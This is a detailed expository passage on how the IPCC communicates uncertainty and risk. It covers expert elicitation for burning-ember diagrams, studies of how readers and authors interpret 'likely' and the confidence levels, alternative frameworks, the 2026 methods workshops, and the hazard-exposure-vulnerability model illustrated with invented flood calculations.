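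### From expert judgements to a coloured bar

During the sixth cycle the IPCC began to use formal expert elicitation for the diagrams. The 2019 special report on land has the best-documented procedure. Its authors borrowed from the Delphi method, in which experts give anonymous estimates over several rounds, and from the Sheffield method, in which a facilitator leads a small group towards an agreed probability distribution. They worked in six steps:

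1. **Choose the experts and fix the rules.** The team wrote a protocol, including a plan for analysing the answers, before it collected any. Eight authors of the report took part, from different chapters, regions and disciplines.
2. **Gather the evidence.** They reviewed more than 300 journal articles and entered the findings in a shared database.
3. **Define the levels.** They agreed on thresholds for each level of risk. A risk was moderate, for example, if it was likely to harm fewer than 1 million people, or to affect between 50 and 300 million hectares.
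4. **Estimate alone.** For each of the three transitions in a bar, every expert gave a lower bound, an upper bound and a best estimate of the temperature, with reasons. The organisers removed the names, plotted the spread and sent the results to everyone.
5. **Revise.** Experts could change their answers after seeing the others' reasons. Those who stood apart from the group usually went back to the literature.
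6. **Discuss.** With a facilitator in charge, one expert presented the bar and the studies behind it, and the group discussed each transition until it reached a consensus.

The last step involves a trade-off, because a narrow transition is more useful to a government than a wide one, but the group can usually have less confidence in it. In an invented example, eight experts give estimates from 1.3 to 3.0°C for the transition from moderate to high risk. The expert who chose 3.0°C then reads a colleague's note about price spikes after bad harvests, which she had left out, and lowers her estimate to 2.2°C. In discussion, the group could agree on 1.3 to 2.6°C with high confidence or on 1.5 to 2.2°C with medium confidence. If it chooses the narrower range, with a best estimate of 1.8°C, the software draws the bar yellow up to 1.5°C, blends yellow and red equally at 1.8°C and makes the bar fully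 red from 2.2°C.

The land report's bar for the stability of food supplies went through these rounds. Between the first and second, the experts' estimates moved closer together for the lowest and highest transitions. Their estimates for the step from moderate to high risk hardly moved, although they had all seen each other's reasons by then. The group still agreed on a range for that step in the discussion. The agreement might reflect a better understanding of the evidence or just the need to finish, and readers can't tell which from the bar. Publishing the plots from the earlier rounds, as Zommers and colleagues did for this bar, lets readers see where the experts disagreed.

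Authors have to combine several such assessments for the Reasons for Concern. More than 110 authors from almost 40 countries contributed to the sixth report's versions. Experts assessing the Amazon forest considered rising tree mortality, larger fires and model projections of a drier climate. They put the three transitions at about 1, 2 and 3°C, with ranges of 0.8 to 1.5°C, 1.5 to 3°C and 2.5 to 4°C. The authors weighed these with similar judgements about ice sheets and coral reefs to draw the bar for large-scale singular events. That bar completes its first transition at 1.0°C, well below the 1.5°C top of the Amazon's first range, so other systems must have lowered it, but the combined bar doesn't show which ones.

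### A data set of every published ember

Almost 90% of the embers the IPCC has published date from the sixth cycle. Marbaix and colleagues collected these and the earlier ones in a database with an online viewer. Each entry contains the temperatures where a transition begins and ends, the confidence rating if there is one, and information about the risk. The IPCC published the underlying numbers only from 2018, so researchers had to read older diagrams' values off the pictures, with an error of about 0.1°C.

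Marbaix and colleagues found that, excluding cases with high adaptation, half of the assessed risks rise from moderate to high between 1.5°C and 2 to 2.3°C of warming. This is consistent with the separate assessment of the Reasons for Concern. The proportion may not hold for all climate risks, because IPCC authors chose which risks to draw, often because they were severe, and the regional embers cover only about half of the world.

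The database also showed that chapters differ in how fully they explain a transition. The reasons are sometimes scattered over many pages with no link to the figure, and in some cases a reader could find them only in notes of the experts' discussions, if such notes exist. Since 2010, authors have been supposed to give a traceable account of their ratings, but for many embers they evidently did not.

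### Criticism of the diagrams

The oldest complaint is that the thresholds are subjective. Critics have argued that IPCC authors use expert judgement differently from one chapter to the next, and have asked them to show the full range of opinions, including disagreements. The main reply is the protocol for the land report, which makes the judgements easier to inspect and probably reduces the influence of dominant personalities. But someone still had to choose the thresholds, such as 1 million people for the end of moderate risk. Zommers and colleagues wanted clearer measures than the land report had used, a more diverse group of experts, and a moderator from outside both the chapter team and the panel.

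Value judgements are harder to deal with. The 2007 chapter listed seven criteria for what makes a vulnerability "key", and deliberately left one of them, the importance of the system at risk, to policymakers. But values can still enter through the choice of measure, such as whether to count dollars or people. In the 2009 update, the bar for aggregate impacts turned red by just over 2°C of warming since 1990, based mainly on economic damage. Smith and colleagues acknowledged that counting the people affected could justify red at a lower temperature. They also warned in the caption that no colour stood for "dangerous" interference, but red still suggests danger to most readers.

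Governments disagreed about the drafts. An American reviewer of the 2001 chapter called the evidence "very speculative" and a poor basis for policy. A German reviewer thought the diagram understated the problem, since corals were already bleaching and glaciers retreating. *Climate change and the geographies of objectivity* (Mahony, 2015) found that people had used the diagram to argue both for and against the existence of a global threshold at which climate change becomes dangerous. The IPCC has never explicitly prescribed such a threshold, but according to *Threshold, budget and deadline*, the diagram played a critical role in establishing the idea.

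Other objections concern the temperature axis. Two degrees by 2050 would leave less time to adapt than two degrees by 2100, but both sit at the same height. The colours reflect exposure, vulnerability and adaptation only as far as the underlying studies included them, and many studies made simple assumptions about adaptation that could make the estimated risk too high or too low. The geographer Diana Liverman has also objected that global bars hide where the harm occurs.

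IPCC authors have responded by drawing more bars. The land report has separate bars for different paths of social and economic development. For its 2019 report on the oceans, the IPCC assessed four kinds of low-lying coast, including large cities and atoll islands, under two levels of adaptation. It scored each place on nine measures of hazard, exposure and vulnerability for three amounts of sea-level rise, from 43 to 110 cm. It then subtracted points for responses such as sea walls and relocation, and converted the totals, which could run from 0 to 75, into colours. The resulting diagram shows how much adaptation could reduce risk, although the "maximum" case assumes few financial, social or political barriers. This is an improvement on a single bar, but it takes longer to read. The scores also need testing, because nobody has shown that a given total corresponds to a given level of harm.

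Readers may also mistake the gradient for a measurement. The colours in the 2001 diagram were blurred on purpose. One author told Mahony that they could not say "1.9 degrees good, 2.1 degrees bad". But in 2004 Michael Mastrandrea and Schneider marked the temperature at which each of the five bars began to turn red, and treated the marks as a probability distribution for the threshold of dangerous climate change. They then calculated that stronger climate policy could cut the chance of crossing it from about 45% to nearly zero. They defended the marks as a consensus estimate, because the bars summarised the work of dozens of lead authors. But the bars describe five kinds of harm, not five estimates of one quantity, so if two of them have begun to turn red, that doesn't mean there is a 40% chance that the climate has become dangerous.

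Smith and colleagues attributed the fuzzy transitions to uncertainty about the temperature, but also wrote that a narrow transition represents a risk that changes rapidly. A wide transition could therefore mean that the risk grows slowly or that the experts don't know where it jumps. A coastal planner would want to know which, because a sudden rise may not leave time to adjust. The confidence ratings help a little, since a wide transition with high confidence probably describes a gradual rise. But they don't show how likely the world is to reach a given temperature. Zommers and colleagues still considered it a challenge to show severity, likelihood and the speed of warming clearly in one picture.

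## 2009 to 2026: how authors and readers use the scales

Calibrated language works only if readers and authors attach roughly the same probability to a phrase, and if two author teams with the same evidence would choose the same phrase. Since 2009, researchers have tested both conditions with experiments on readers, surveys of IPCC authors and counts of the calibrated phrases in the reports. Readers and authors often depart from the published definitions, and scholars still disagree about what "confidence" is supposed to measure.

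### What readers make of "very likely"

In 2009 the psychologist David Budescu and colleagues showed American volunteers sentences from the IPCC's 2007 report and asked what probabilities the phrases conveyed. Some volunteers saw only the words, while others also saw the numerical range beside each phrase. Those who saw only the words gave answers too close to 50% for phrases such as "very likely" and "very unlikely", and their answers varied with their views on climate change. Those who also saw the ranges gave answers closer to the IPCC's definitions, regardless of their politics.

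Budescu's team repeated the experiment in 24 countries and 17 languages for a 2014 paper and found the same pattern. The ranges also made readers of different languages agree more closely on what the terms meant.

These errors matter most for the outcome the phrase does not mention. A reader who takes "very likely" to mean 70% believes there is a 30% chance that the event will not happen, when the authors meant at most 10%.

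*Confidence levels and likelihood terms in IPCC reports* (Kause, Bruine de Bruin and colleagues, 2022) reviewed related experiments and found that people disagree more about "likely" than about "unlikely". They also agree more about a term on its own than in a sentence about climate, probably because their beliefs about the subject affect how they read the sentence. Part of the gap may therefore come from disbelief, since someone who distrusts climate models can understand "very likely" and still write down 60%.

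Printing the numerical range beside each term takes almost no effort, and the InterAcademy Council recommended it in 2010. IPCC summaries still usually give the ranges once, in a footnote. The inline form "likely (66–100%)" does look odd on the page, though, and a reader may settle on the midpoint of 83%, which the authors never claimed.

### What IPCC authors make of it

In 2018, Kause and colleagues also emailed a survey to authors working on the IPCC's sixth assessment cycle, and 346 opened it, though many skipped questions. Each expert saw "likely" and "very unlikely", paired with high or medium confidence, and gave the lower and upper ends of the probability range they thought each phrase conveyed. They answered once for the phrases alone and once for sentences from IPCC reports.

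| Phrase | Experts' ranges that fell inside the published one |
|---|---|
| Likely, high confidence | 50% |
| Likely, medium confidence | 18% |
| Very unlikely, high confidence | 42% |
| Very unlikely, medium confidence | 20% |

The test was strict, so an answer of "60 to 80%" for "likely" was marked wrong because the published range starts at 66%. Of the 111 experts who identified with a single discipline, 29% got none of their eight ranges right. Kause and colleagues suspected that many respondents were new to the IPCC and recommended training.

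The drop for medium confidence is more interesting than the low scores, because the 2010 guidance note defines "likely" as 66 to 100% at every confidence level. The experts instead treated medium confidence as a reason to discount the likelihood rating, moving both ends of their ranges towards 50% and making the ranges slightly wider.

The survey also asked which confidence level the experts would assign to different combinations of evidence and agreement. When evidence is limited and agreement is low, the note allows authors to report those two ratings without a confidence level, but only 12% of the experts did so. The strength of the evidence influenced the experts' confidence levels slightly more than agreement did, perhaps because the note explains in more detail how to judge evidence.

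Among physical scientists, 81% said they always or very frequently followed the note, compared with about half of the engineers, life scientists and social scientists. Only 16 physical scientists answered, so the exact gap means little, but the comments also suggest a difference between disciplines. One expert asked, "What is the likelihood that mainstream neoclassic economics is right about things?" The scales are poorly suited to that question because schools of economics differ over how to look at a problem as well as over what will happen.

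### The words in the reports

Janzwood (2020), in *Confident, likely, or both*, counted the uncertainty terms in three IPCC special reports from 2018 and 2019 and interviewed 14 authors and Bureau members. The two 2019 summaries had about 11 uncertainty terms per page, up from an average of 4.3 in the summaries of the 2007 assessment. Confidence terms had become dominant, making up 79% of all uncertainty terms in the 2018 summary and 94% and 98% in the 2019 summaries. Ratings of evidence and agreement had almost disappeared from the summaries but remained common in the chapters.

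Terms for low certainty disappeared in the same way between chapter and summary. This follows the 2010 note, but the authors were also short of space and needed governments to approve the text. One author imagined the governments' reply to a list of low-confidence findings: "Tell us the things you know, not the things you don't know." The summary therefore shows where knowledge is solid but includes little about where it is thin, which a minister deciding which research to fund would need to know.

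Janzwood's interviews also show that some authors assigned ratings casually. Authors did IPCC work on evenings and weekends, and some teams wrote their sections first and added the uncertainty terms at the end. A chapter leader strongly encouraged one author to end each section with a sentence containing such a term. Authors also commonly merged two separately rated findings into one broader finding with a single new rating. Some took care to keep a clear link back to the chapter, but no guidance explained how to combine the ratings. The interviews have a gap, since only two of the 14 interviewees had ever worked on a Working Group I report, where most of the likelihood terms appear.

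Herrando-Pérez, Bradshaw and colleagues (2019), in *Statistical Language Backs Conservatism in Climate-Change Assessments*, counted 3,191 calibrated terms in the Working Group I volume of the fifth report. In its Summary for Policymakers, 59% of the confidence terms were in the low to medium range, and 58% of the likelihood terms were "likely" or "unlikely", the weaker end of the scale. The strongest terms, such as "virtually certain", made up at most 8% in any part they compared. The researchers called this tone "remarkably conservative", given the overwhelming consensus that humans are changing the climate, and blamed the IPCC's guidance, the complexity of the science and political pressure.

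The count is useful, but showing that the authors were too cautious would require comparing each rating with the evidence behind it. The consensus concerns one claim, that humans are warming the planet, while the 3,191 terms cover thousands of narrower claims, many of which are uncertain. When Herrando-Pérez and colleagues ranked the report's headline statements, the one on human influence scored at the top of the confidence scale and second from the top of the likelihood scale. Authors also state established facts without any term, so the count leaves out the best-supported findings.

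### Calibrated wording as a bargaining tool

Government delegates use the scales too. O'Reilly's chapter *Uncertainty* follows the online session of July and August 2021 that approved the Working Group I summary for the sixth report. Saudi Arabia's delegates complained at the start, and repeatedly afterward, that some passages lacked calibrated language. They objected to "unequivocally" in the headline statement on human influence. The agreed sentence referred to warming of the "atmosphere, ocean, and land" instead of the "climate system". In another paragraph, the Saudi delegates wanted to keep "main" rather than use "dominant", arguing that "dominant" is not an IPCC-calibrated term.

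Germany's delegates, by contrast, asked why the summary called it "virtually certain" that land would keep warming faster than the ocean surface, instead of stating this as a fact. The authors defended the term, saying that natural variability could temporarily hide the difference in the near term.

O'Reilly reads the Saudi interventions as a tactic to slow the session and raise doubts about anything without a number. They can also improve a text, because the guidance calls for the ratings that delegates request. In the cases above, the science survived with small changes. The larger effect may come before the session, when authors drop findings they expect to be too much trouble to defend, but nobody can count these omissions. Janzwood's interviewees said of the 2019 reports that approval sessions rarely dwelt on particular uncertainty terms, so the 2021 session may have been unusually contentious.

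### Whether confidence qualifies a likelihood or replaces it

The confusion among authors arises because the scales can be read in two ways. Wüthrich, a philosopher of science, distinguished these readings in 2017, and Janzwood found both among IPCC authors.

The first reading, that confidence and likelihood both measure how far to trust a finding, cannot explain why IPCC authors publish findings with both ratings. On this reading the scales are alternatives, and authors use likelihood when they have numbers and confidence when they don't. One interviewee said that "very confident" and "very likely" represent similar levels of trust. An author who doubts a model lowers the likelihood from "very likely" to "likely", and the reader gets one rating to act on. But in 2013 IPCC authors judged a climate sensitivity above 6°C "very unlikely" with medium confidence, which would be two different answers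 to one question if the scales measured the same thing.

On the second reading, which most interviewees held, likelihood is the result of a model or statistical analysis, and confidence is the authors' judgement of that result. This explains why a finding can carry both terms, but it means that a likelihood given alone no longer expresses anyone's judgement. A 2019 report stated that Arctic sea ice had "very likely" shrunk since 1979 in every month of the year. If "very likely", meaning a probability of 90 to 100%, is only the output of an analysis, the reader still has to find out whether the authors believed it.

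Janzwood wanted the IPCC to adopt the second reading officially, with three rules. Authors would name the analysis behind each likelihood, give a likelihood only when they had high confidence in the analysis, and add a confidence level for the finding as a whole. If the authors' medium confidence in 2013 reflected doubts about the models, under the second rule they would have had to drop "very unlikely" for values above 6°C, and planners would have lost the only figure they had for the worst case.

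The philosopher Eric Winsberg suggested that confidence describes how resilient a likelihood is to new evidence. This matches the difference between the fair coin and the unknown one. It works best if authors first include all their doubts in the likelihood, making it their own best judgement, and then use confidence to show how far that judgement might shift. Neither rating is then a correction to the other. IPCC authors would need retraining to use the scales this way, because the experts in the survey treated medium confidence as a reason to discount the likelihood.

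### Whether agreement is evidence

A confidence level combines evidence with agreement, but it is unclear what agreement adds. The 2010 note already counts consistency as part of the strength of the evidence, so if agreement means that studies reach similar results, authors count consistency twice. If agreement means that experts share an opinion, its value depends on how they came to share it.

A rating of "high agreement" can describe experts who reached their views independently or experts who all repeated one study's conclusion, but independent agreement is stronger evidence. In a hypothetical example, an assessor gives a claim a 50% chance of being true before hearing from five experts, each of whom is right 70% of the time. If all five independently judge the claim true, each opinion multiplies the odds by 7/3. The odds rise to about 69 to 1, a probability of nearly 99%. If all five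 read the same study and repeat its conclusion, they count as one opinion, and the probability is 70%.

Recording agreement is still useful because disagreement is informative. When evidence is robust but agreement is low, specialists have plenty of data but dispute what it means, so the theory needs work. When evidence is limited but agreement is high, they share a view that few studies have tested, so more studies are needed. A team could rate both cases "medium confidence". For this reason, an expert in the Kause survey refused to use confidence levels and reported only the separate ratings for evidence and agreement. Those ratings have almost disappeared from the summaries, so most readers cannot tell the two cases apart.

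In 2017, Katharine Mach and colleagues, several of whom had helped run the IPCC's assessments, proposed replacing the confidence scale with five labels for scientific understanding: limited, emerging, medium, divergent and robust. The label "divergent" shows that experts are split, which no confidence level does. But unlike confidence levels, the five labels don't form a simple ranking from low to high.

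### Nested probability ranges

Casey Helgeson, Richard Bradley and Brian Hill tried to give the pairs of ratings an exact meaning. The paper *The IPCC Uncertainty Framework* explains their model, using climate sensitivity as the example, before arguing against it. It works as follows:

1. The authors collect several probability distributions for climate sensitivity.
2. They sort the distributions by plausibility. In the example, two are in the top group and three in the second, and the rest are barely credible.
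3. The top group alone represents medium confidence. The top two groups together, five distributions in all, represent high confidence.
4. To rate a claim, the authors take the lowest and highest probability that any distribution in the set gives it.

Of the two distributions in the top group, one gives a sensitivity above 6°C almost no chance and the other gives it just under 10%. The authors can therefore call it "very unlikely" with medium confidence. If one of the three added distributions gave it 25% (an invented figure), the authors could claim only a range of 0 to 25%, which is "unlikely", with high confidence. The range at a higher confidence level is always at least as wide as the range at a lower one.

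This approach is attractive because it makes confidence useful in decisions. In Hill's theory of choice, the stakes determine how much confidence a decision needs. A city planning a cheap, reversible measure could use the narrow range, while one building a barrier to last a century would use the wide one. The 2019 land report's burning embers involved the same trade-off between a narrow range and higher confidence.

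Kause and colleagues pointed out that their survey seems to contradict the model, since experts gave wider ranges for medium confidence than for high. The two are compatible because they make different comparisons. The model describes how much authors can claim from a fixed body of evidence. In the survey, the term was fixed, and a lower confidence level suggested worse evidence. IPCC authors would probably still find the model unintuitive at first.

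A harder objection is that the model requires distributions that are each based on all the evidence, and according to *The IPCC Uncertainty Framework*, hardly any exist. Even for climate sensitivity, which is among the best-studied quantities in the field, Sherwood and colleagues produced one of the first only in 2020. Most published distributions rest on one line of evidence, such as ancient climates or recent warming. The paper argues that ranking these by plausibility would be a mistake, because they are partial results that authors should combine.

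For example, suppose that a low value of climate sensitivity starts with a 50% chance, and that two independent lines of evidence each reduce it to 10%. In the nested model, the lowest and highest probabilities are both 10%, so the answer is 10%. Combining the evidence instead gives odds of 1/9 × 1/9, or 1 to 81, a probability of about 1.2%. IPCC authors reasoned in the second way in the sixth report. Because separate lines of evidence each made a sensitivity below 2°C improbable, they concluded that it was even less probable.

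The paper also objects that nobody has a principled way to rank distributions that do use all the evidence. This is less damaging, because authors already assign the present confidence levels by judgement, without a formula. A team could skip the published curves and ask its members for one range they would defend with medium confidence and another with high confidence. Two teams might still mean different things by "high", as they do now. So the objection rules out applying the model mechanically to published studies, but its main idea is still usable in expert elicitation.

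### Strength of knowledge

The risk researcher Terje Aven, sometimes writing with Ortwin Renn, criticised the framework's conceptual foundations. Most statisticians who treat probability as a degree of belief would say that confidence in a claim is the probability that it is true. The 2010 note tells authors not to interpret confidence as a probability, yet describes it as a judgement about the validity of a finding. Aven and Renn found this muddled.

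Aven's alternative is for assessors to state both a probability and the strength of the knowledge behind it. An assessor's probability for an event A is always P(A | K), the probability of A given K, where K is the data, models and assumptions she relied on. K may be poor or wrong, and the probability alone doesn't show this. In a scheme Aven developed with Roger Flage, knowledge is strong if the assumptions are very reasonable, there is plenty of reliable data, experts broadly agree, and they understand the process well. Knowledge is weak if even one of these conditions fails badly, and moderate in cases in between.

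Aven's rating of knowledge overlaps with the IPCC's confidence scale but differs in two ways. First, it rates assumptions separately, whereas the IPCC's scheme leaves them in the explanatory text. Second, assessors can give a probability even when knowledge is weak. Where IPCC authors could report only "limited evidence, low agreement" about the collapse of an ice sheet, Aven's assessor could write "about 5%, weak knowledge", which gives a planner a starting estimate and a warning that little knowledge supports it.

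The scheme has weaknesses too. Because one bad failure is enough for a "weak" rating, nearly every assessment of an unprecedented disaster will be rated weak, and the rating won't help tell such disasters apart. A reader may also remember the 5% and forget the warning. Expert agreement is still on the list, even though five experts may agree only because they read the same study. For rare and severe risks, though, a number with a warning seems more useful than no number, provided the two always appear together.

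### Making the ratings repeatable

Other researchers have kept the scales and tried to improve how authors choose ratings. The volume of research makes this harder. Al Khourdajie (2025), in *The role of artificial intelligence in climate change scientific assessments*, reports that the first IPCC assessment cited a number of studies equal to about 60% of the climate literature, and the sixth only about 15%. Some of the decline may reflect a preference for better papers, but a team that has read a fraction of the studies cannot easily judge how much evidence there is or how consistent it is.

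Systematic reviews are one answer. The reviewers write down the question, the search terms and the criteria for including a study before they begin, so another team can repeat the work. Health researchers then often rate the body of evidence with a framework called GRADE. They check it for five problems:

- bias in the design of the studies
- results that conflict
- studies that address a somewhat different question or population
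- estimates that are too imprecise
- studies missing because nobody published them

GRADE treats agreement between studies as a property of the evidence and has no separate score for agreement between experts, so it avoids the double counting in the IPCC's scheme.

*Adapting the GRADE approach to guide the evidence assessment in IPCC reports* (2024) proposed a combination of GRADE and the IPCC's own framework, which its developers refined with IPCC authors. In January 2026, Miersch, Lamb and colleagues recommended a version for studies that measure what a climate policy achieved after it took effect, in *Operationalising the IPCC uncertainty guidance for climate policy evaluation*. They observed that confidence statements often rest on expert judgement that nobody else could replicate, and offered intermediate steps for subjects without a systematic review. Michael Mastrandrea, the first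 author of the 2010 note, is a co-author of the paper.

A hypothetical team has twelve evaluations of carbon taxes, ten of which find that emissions fell. Under the 2010 note, it might write "medium confidence" and give a paragraph of reasons. With a GRADE-style checklist, it would record that most of the studies had a sound comparison group, that two conflicted with the rest, and that nearly all came from rich countries. A reader who disagreed with the rating could point to the step where the team went wrong. The checklist suits questions with many comparable studies but offers little for an event that has never happened, because there is nothing to review.

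For such cases, *The use of decision making under deep uncertainty in the IPCC* (2024) recommends wider use of methods that do not start from an agreed probability. Analysts test a plan against many possible futures and look for the conditions in which it fails. These methods can help a city choose a sea wall, but the city still has to decide which failures to take seriously, and even a rough probability helps with that decision.

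### The seventh assessment cycle

The IPCC does not appear to have replaced the 2010 note for its seventh cycle. It kept the note for the sixth so that readers could compare the fifth and sixth reports. In February 2025 governments approved a workshop on methods of assessment, and the IPCC asked participants to work "within the framework of existing principles and procedures". One aim of the workshop was to recommend how systematic reviews could strengthen assessments of uncertainty.

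The workshop took place in Reading, England, in February 2026, alongside another on Indigenous, local and practitioner knowledge. The IPCC's *Background material* (2026) for participants, which the Panel did not endorse, still cited the 2010 note as the basis for confidence statements. It described GRADE as complementary and suggested that more detailed guidance for particular kinds of evidence could supplement the note. The IPCC's slides from the opening session (2026) listed confidence language among the specific requirements of an assessment.

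The background paper also said that AI cannot assign confidence or likelihood ratings, citing research in which language models were overconfident. That research covered models from 2025 or earlier, so it is weak evidence for a permanent limit. The rules for the special report on cities leave the ratings to humans however capable models become, because they make authors fully responsible for their text and bar them from using AI to draw scientific conclusions.

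Both workshops produced recommendations for the IPCC to consider, according to the University of Reading. In its report on the knowledge workshop, the IPCC (2026) stressed that these were "recommendations, not decisions", which authors, the Bureau or governments would have to take up. A review of the IPCC's general procedures is also due and could be an occasion to revise the scales. But the seventh report is already under way. The IPCC (2026) announced in July that experts could review the first full draft of the Working Group I volume from 10 August to 2 October 2026. A new scale now would force authors to reconsider ratings they have already made, so the IPCC probably won't fully replace the scales before the eighth cycle.

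## 2012 to 2022: risk as hazard, exposure and vulnerability

The IPCC splits a climate risk into hazard, exposure and vulnerability to explain what makes it large or small, which likelihood and confidence don't do. It took this split from disaster research, adopted it in a 2012 special report on extreme events, and kept revising it until the sixth assessment report.

### From disaster research to the IPCC

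Before the 1990s, most studies of disaster risk concentrated on the hazard, such as the size of a flood. Some researchers had objected since the 1970s that this left out much of the explanation, because the same storm can ruin one town and barely damage another. Disaster records support their objection, since many disasters follow weather that is not statistically extreme. *Climate Change* (Lavell, Oppenheimer and colleagues, 2012), the opening chapter of the special report, cited a database of tens of thousands of small and medium disasters in 29 countries.

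The special report grew out of an agreement between the IPCC and the UN's disaster reduction body, whose fields used "vulnerability" differently. In 2007 the IPCC had included exposure in vulnerability, which it treated as a function of the climate change a system is exposed to, its sensitivity, and its capacity to adapt. Lavell and colleagues redefined vulnerability as "the propensity or predisposition to be adversely affected", which is a property of the people or things themselves. Exposure became a separate term for their presence in places where a physical event could harm them.

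Suppose two villages have identical houses and equal savings, but one lies beside a river that floods more each decade. Under the 2007 definition, the riverside village is more vulnerable, and becomes more so as the flooding increases. Under the 2012 definition, the villages are equally vulnerable, but only the riverside one is exposed. The newer definition is more useful to a government that has paid for stronger houses, because it can see the reduction in vulnerability even if the flooding gets worse.

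The 2012 report did not always separate exposure from vulnerability. *Determinants of Risk* (Cardona, van Aalst and colleagues, 2012) states that nobody can be vulnerable to an extreme event without being exposed to it. It also states that when a hazard reaches a new area, it reveals vulnerability that was already there. The second statement fits the new definition better.

The fifth report made the split famous in 2014 with a figure known as the "propeller", in which hazards, exposure and vulnerability are three blades that meet at risk. The IPCC (2016) explained that changes in the climate (on the left of the figure) and in society (on the right) drive all three. The figure also covered hazardous trends, such as slow sea level rise, whereas the 2012 definition of a hazard had mentioned only events.

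The definition of risk changed over the same years:

| Document | What risk means | Where exposure belongs |
|---|---|---|
| 2007 report | Vulnerability was the main concept | Inside vulnerability |
| 2012 special report | The likelihood of severe disruption to a community within a set period | Separate |
| 2014 report | The potential for consequences where "something of value is at stake" and the outcome is uncertain | Separate |
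| 2020 guidance | The potential for adverse consequences, from climate change or from responses to it | Separate |

### The 2020 definitions

The 2020 wording comes from the guidance by Reisinger and colleagues, a group of IPCC authors, Bureau members and support staff from all three working groups. The IPCC did not formally endorse the guidance. In it they defined risk and risk management, while the sixth report's glossary defined the three components. Adamo, Sperotto and colleagues (2024), in *Unpacking the Semantics of Risk in Climate Change Discourses*, quote the glossary entries. Slightly shortened, the definitions are:

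| Term | Definition |
|---|---|
| Risk | "The potential for adverse consequences for human or ecological systems", whose values and objectives differ |
| Risk from climate impacts | The result of dynamic interactions between climate-related hazards and the exposure and vulnerability of the affected system |
| Risk from responses | The potential for a response to miss its goal, or to harm other goals of society |
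| Risk management | Plans, actions or policies to make adverse consequences less likely or smaller |
| Hazard | The potential occurrence of a physical event or trend, natural or human-induced, that may cause harm or damage |
| Exposure | The presence of people, ecosystems, infrastructure or other assets in places and settings where they could suffer harm |
| Vulnerability | The propensity or predisposition to be adversely affected |

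"Potential" implies uncertainty, so a harm that is certain to happen is not a risk. For example, more air conditioning will definitely increase electricity demand, so Reisinger and colleagues call that a trade-off. The uncertainty can lie in the hazard, the exposure or the vulnerability. Authors who assume that one of these stays constant must say so, because a change in society can reverse the direction of the result.

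Calling something a "hazard" implies that it is harmful. In an example from Adamo and colleagues, heavier seasonal snow destroys a farmer's crops but brings customers to a ski resort. Working Group I therefore introduced the neutral term "climatic impact driver" for events and trends whose effects could be good or bad.

### A flood example

An invented town shows how the components combine. Its river floods in 2% of years, 1,000 homes stand in the flood plain, and a flood damages 30% of them. On average, floods damage 0.02 × 1,000 × 0.30 = 6 homes a year. Each row below starts from this baseline and changes one or more of the factors.

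| What changes | Yearly flood probability | Homes in the flood plain | Share damaged | Average homes damaged per year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 2% | 1,000 | 30% | 6 |
| Warming doubles the frequency of floods | **4%** | 1,000 | 30% | 12 |
| Restored wetlands upstream hold back water | **1%** | 1,000 | 30% | 3 |
| The town buys and clears 400 homes | 2% | **600** | 30% | 3.6 |
| Owners fit flood doors and raise the wiring | 2% | 1,000 | **15%** | 3 |
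| Warming, cleared homes and flood doors together | **4%** | **600** | **15%** | 3.6 |

The wetlands reduce the hazard, clearing homes reduces exposure, and flood doors reduce vulnerability. Cutting greenhouse gas emissions would also limit the hazard, but slowly and only if many countries took part. Cardona and colleagues argued that disaster policy should mainly address exposure and vulnerability, since governments can often change these within a few years. The last row supports this argument, because the town loses fewer homes than it did at the start even though the hazard has doubled. A study that counted only floods would have reported that the risk had doubled.

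### What the multiplication sign means

Because the factors are multiplied, the expected loss is zero if any factor is zero, and halving any factor halves the loss. Wetlands and flood doors each save three homes a year, so the town can compare them by cost.

The product is an average, however, and the town loses 300 homes in a flood year and none in other years. Another town that lost 12 homes every second year would also average six a year, but local builders could repair 12 homes between floods and would struggle with 300. A planner who cares about ruin therefore needs to know the size of the worst loss as well as the product.

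Real floods also come in many sizes, and the number of homes reached and the share damaged both depend on the depth of the water. An analyst has to calculate the product for each size of flood and add up the results:

expected loss = Σ (probability of a flood of that size × homes it reaches × share it damages)

Suppose the town also faces an extreme flood with a probability of 0.2% a year, which would reach 3,000 homes and damage 80% of them. That adds an average of 4.8 damaged homes a year, for a total of 10.8. Flood doors halve the damage from the ordinary flood but might reduce the share damaged in the extreme one only to 75%. The total then falls to 7.5, a cut of less than a third. Cardona and colleagues had high confidence that vulnerability generally explains much of the damage from smaller, frequent events, while the intensity of the event and the exposure matter more for the most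 extreme ones.

The IPCC's definition of risk doesn't require this arithmetic. Lavell and colleagues presented the product of three factors as a convenient expression common in disaster management, and noted that analysts rarely do a full probabilistic calculation, partly because they lack data. Multiplying is also misleading when the factors are scores. If an assessor rates hazard 4, exposure 2 and vulnerability 3 on five-point scales, the product of 24 has no unit, and a place scoring 24 doesn't necessarily face twice the risk of one scoring 12.

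### Why the factors are not independent

The most serious objection to the split is that a change in one factor often changes the others. Cardona and colleagues gave the example of dikes, which protect people at first but encourage them to settle behind them, so the risk may grow in the long term.

Suppose the invented town builds a dike that cuts the yearly probability of a flood from 2% to 0.5%, and the average loss from 6 homes a year to 1.5. Over the next thirty years, the number of homes on the protected land grows to 3,000. Their owners have never seen a flood and don't fit flood doors, so a flood that gets past the dike would damage half of the homes. The average loss is now 0.005 × 3,000 × 0.5 = 7.5 homes a year, more than before the dike, and a single flood would damage 1,500 homes instead of 300.

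The product is correct at both dates, but it would be an error to change the flood probability and leave the other two numbers as they were. An assessor can avoid this by estimating all three again for each policy and period, but this requires predicting where people will build. The 2012 report acknowledged that methods for quantifying such changes were underdeveloped.

### Why the IPCC added responses

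A response to a risk, such as a dike, can create a new risk. Working Group III had long written about the risks of climate policy, but the IPCC's headline messages were mostly about the risks of climate change itself. A government choosing a policy has to weigh both. Bioenergy crops, for example, can reduce emissions but also take land from food crops. Reisinger and colleagues therefore made risks from responses a separate part of the definition.

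They also warned that hazard, exposure and vulnerability do not generally fit this branch. For example, if a government introduces a carbon price and a coal plant loses its value, the weather did not directly cause the investors' loss.

Simpson, Mach and colleagues (2021), in *A framework for complex climate change risk assessment*, made response a fourth determinant of risk, alongside hazard, exposure and vulnerability. They counted inaction as a response, partly because this helps explain why officials sometimes fail to act. For example, a mayor may know that the sea is rising but fear voters who oppose a coastal plan. Six of the paper's 22 authors had also worked on the 2020 guidance, which reserves "risk" for bad outcomes, but the paper uses the term for good outcomes as well.

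In the sixth report, the IPCC chose a milder version and drew responses as "wings" on the three propeller blades, to show that responses modify all three factors. This suits the flood example, where the dike already appears as a lower flood probability and a larger number of homes, so a fourth factor for "response" would count it twice. But the wings don't cover the coal plant, which needs the separate branch in the guidance.

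### Risks that compound, cascade and aggregate

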